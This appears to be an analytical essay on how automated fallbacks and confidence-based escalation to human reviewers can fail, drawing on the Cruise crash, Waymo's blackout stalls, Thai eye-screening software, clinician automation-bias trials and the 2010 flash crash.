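On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

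| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
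| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Pulling over was the car's fallback, meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise, Exponent found that the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had not misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had little reason to pull over, but its map did not show this. If its wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

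A fallback is also an action, and the Cruise car took this one on weak evidence. The software last identified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car braked for an unidentified object that the software treated as a possible person. If driving off with someone trapped underneath does 1,000 units of harm, and blocking the lane while someone checks does 2, the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.2%. An estimate that low isn't justified when the car has just hit what may be a person and lost track of them.

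Asking for help would have taken little time, since remote staff connected within five seconds. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticized earlier incidents in which the cars blocked traffic.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Yet Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left it out, as Koopman points out. Statistics on failed fallbacks may therefore miss some of the worst cases if they rely on companies' own reports.

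### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers lost power at one point and videos showed several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his home.

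Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a San Francisco blackout, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo later suspended the service and told its cars to park. The mayor said that he had asked the company to remove the cars after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025).

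Waymo mainly blames the failed traffic lights for the gridlock. Its account does not say how many requests the cars sent, how long the delays lasted or how many cars stopped, so it is hard to judge how much the confirmation checks contributed. It also does not show what would have happened without the checks. Some of the cars that asked for help might have crossed safely, and others might have hit someone.

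One car that waits 30 seconds at a dark junction does little harm, but five cars waiting there can block it. Each extra stop therefore does more harm when more cars have already stopped, whereas the harm per stop is constant in the simple form of Chow's rule. Lowering the confidence threshold would get the cars moving, but they would be acting on weaker evidence at junctions where other road users are also confused.

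Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It is now sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut. The information would help less if an earthquake also blocked roads and cut the cars' data connections.

California's new rules require companies to respond within 30 seconds when first responders use a car's two-way link, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The article's summary of the rules mentions no limit on how long a company may take to answer a request from one of its own cars.

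### How many reviewers a confidence gate needs

Suppose a prescribing service makes 10,000 decisions an hour and escalates 2% of them to human reviewers, and each review takes three minutes. Those 200 reviews would occupy ten people for the full hour, without breaks. If a pharmacy database then fails, the software can no longer confirm which drugs patients are taking, so its confidence falls in many cases at once and it escalates 20% of its decisions.

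| | Normal hour | Database failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions escalated | 2% | 20% |
| Cases to review | 200 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 10 | 100 |
| Cases left after an hour with ten reviewers | 0 | 1,800 |
| Time per case if ten reviewers must finish them all | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |

If reviewers take the cases in order, a patient who joins the queue at the end of that hour waits nine hours. The backlog never clears, because the normal workload already takes up all ten reviewers' time. With 12 reviewers, the failure would leave a backlog of 1,760 cases, which would take 44 hours to clear because the service could handle 40 more cases an hour than normally arrive.

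Ten reviewers are too few even on an ordinary day, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers with no spare time cannot clear the queue that forms in busy periods. A company that staffs for the average escalation rate will therefore have too few people, and the shortage will be worst when something has gone wrong. Waymo said its confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

Escalation rates can rise this sharply because the cases share a cause, as the errors did in the fleet of cars described earlier, which all had the same flaw. If the cases were independent, more than 250 escalations in an hour would be rare.

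### Rejected photographs in Thailand

A fallback can also fail outside an emergency because people cannot easily use it. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's software to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and getting a specialist's reading of a photograph could take up to ten weeks, according to Slashdot. In principle, the software could return a result in less than ten minutes.

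Google had set a high standard for image quality so that the software would not diagnose from a poor photograph. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share at 8% to 39% for screening in Thailand. Patients with rejected images had to spend time and money visiting a specialist elsewhere. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part to spare them the journey.

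Whether rejecting a poor photograph is safer than grading it depends on how many patients then see a specialist. Suppose the software rejects the photographs of 210 out of 1,000 patients, and 21 of the 210 have disease that needs treatment. If only 22% see a specialist, about 16 of the 21 go undetected. If the software instead graded the photographs and detected 70% of the cases, it would miss about six.

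The 22% figure comes from the earlier US trial of young people with diabetes, so the share in Thailand could be quite different, and the other figures are invented. The calculation also omits the risk that patients who receive a false all-clear from a poor photograph may ignore later symptoms. Still, a rule that rejects blurred images can leave more disease untreated than one that accepts them. Better lighting or a second photograph would improve on both rules.

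These observations date from an early deployment, and current software may reject fewer images. In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so no result depended on the software alone. The study referred 2,412 of its 7,651 patients (31.5%) because of eye disease, poor eyesight or images that the software could not grade. Checking every image was feasible for a few thousand patients over 15 months, but 200 specialists could not easily do it for 4.5 million.

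### Whether reviewers correct the errors

Escalating a case prevents harm only if the reviewer makes a better decision than the software would have. In several experiments where software gave doctors a wrong answer, automation bias was often severe.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. According to the review, these figures may not apply in practice because the AI system was simulated.

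A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants, all doctors registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the other group's six.

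| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, they reduced correct first-choice diagnoses in those cases by about 29 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although doing so was optional, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

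The trial was small, and its patients were fictitious. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether doctors would do better without AI advice. But many participants accepted wrong recommendations even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about four times as long as the reviewers in the staffing example. In the database failure, ten reviewers would have 18 seconds per case.

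An imperfect reviewer changes the threshold for escalation. If the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors, escalating a case prevents an expected harm of (1 − p) × c × E and causes a delay that does harm A. The agent should then act alone when

p > 1 − A/(c × E).

In the earlier blood pressure example, a wrong renewal did 1,000 units of harm and a referral did 20, so the threshold was 0.98 for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer corrects only 45% of the errors, the threshold falls to about 0.956. If the reviewer corrects 2% or fewer, escalation is never worthwhile. The formula applies only if reviewers never turn a correct decision into a wrong one. If they sometimes do, the case for escalation is weaker.

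Reviewers may do better if they can see how doubtful a recommendation is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong ChatGPT recommendations. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average assessment of three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

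This result gives some support to LaRocco and colleagues, who want software to explain its uncertainty when it refers a case. However, the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which helped. If the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light would be green, which might make doctors trust the wrong answer more.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. It found no detectable difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But an overall comparison is weak evidence of what doctors do in the few cases that matter for escalation, where a chatbot is badly wrong.

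*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. Sending such a model's cases to a doctor might therefore add delay without making decisions more accurate.

### When trading programs paused together

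When a trading agent stops, it affects the people who were relying on it to buy or sell. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts based on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The futures price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes after 2:41.

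During the flash crash, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price movement so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but many programs paused at about the same time, and some firms then withdrew from the market completely. The regulators' preliminary findings also suggested that the withdrawal of electronic market makers might have made the fall worse, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

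Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares at about $40, and an investor orders 3,000 sold at the best available price. If one firm pauses, the other nine can still buy them all, but if eight pause, the remaining two buy 2,000 and the other 1,000 go to the next-highest offer, however low. On 6 May, some shares sold for a cent or less because the only offers left were stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments before.

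A halt in the futures market worked much better. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

When individual firms pause, other people's sell orders keep arriving and trade against the few remaining buy orders. An exchange-wide halt stops those sell orders too, so nobody sells at an absurd price while buyers reconsider. One episode cannot prove that the five-second halt caused the recovery. The halt also did not protect individual shares, many of which kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The regulators concluded that futures and share markets needed to coordinate their halts more closely, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

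Confidence gates could cause the same problem as the automatic pauses. If prices fall unusually fast and the confidence scores of 100 firms' trading programs all drop below their thresholds, the programs may all stop buying at once. Each firm would avoid a doubtful trade, but investors who need to sell would find no buyers.

### Designing and testing a fallback

Supporters of confidence gates can reply that these are failures of particular fallbacks, and that engineers can design and test a fallback like any other function. The incidents partly support this reply, since most of them suggest a practical improvement. Cruise could have kept its car still after a collision until sensors or remote staff had located everyone nearby. A clinic can improve its lighting, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once.

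A service can also plan a different fallback for periods when reviewers cannot keep up. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 cases escalated in the database failure involve high-risk drugs. Ten reviewers could handle these first, in 90 minutes. The service might give the other 1,700 patients a few days' supply of their existing drugs and review their cases later. Some of those prescriptions would be wrong, but the small supply would limit the harm, and patients would not miss doses while they waited.

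A developer can show that a fallback is safer than acting only by comparing the outcomes of each in similar cases. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent's chance of failure is not the most useful quantity for deciding when to intervene, because it does not show whether intervening would change the outcome. Suppose a human could raise the chance of success from 30% to 32% on one task and from 80% to 99% on another. A gate based on confidence alone would escalate the first task before the second, although the human could help far more on the second.

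A prescribing service could measure this difference with a randomised trial. For low-risk drugs, it would randomly choose whether to renew requests that fall just below the threshold or refer them to a clinician. Researchers would count side effects, missed doses and hospital admissions in both groups. If 1% of patients came to harm in one group and 2% in the other, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be unethical for high-risk drugs if there were already good reason to think one option was more dangerous.

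The service should also test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue, at both normal and emergency workloads. Staff would have to catch these errors before any prescription reached a patient. If reviewers correct 90% of the errors when they have three minutes per case but only 40% when they have 18 seconds, the service can use those figures in the formula for the escalation threshold. It would also learn how much harm it could prevent by hiring more reviewers.

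Developers of autonomous vehicles cannot stop cars at random in live traffic, but they can test fallbacks in simulations and on closed tracks. One track test should check that the car stays still after a collision when a dummy is under it. For stops on public roads, developers could record how long the car blocked the road and whether other drivers had to swerve, then simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going. A test of the remote service should include simultaneous help requests from hundreds of cars.

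A trading firm can test whether a pause limits its own losses, but not what happens when its competitors pause too. An exchange or regulator could simulate a day like 6 May 2010 with many firms' programs running together. It could then compare the prices investors receive when each firm pauses separately, when the exchange halts trading for everyone, and when the programs continue within fixed limits.
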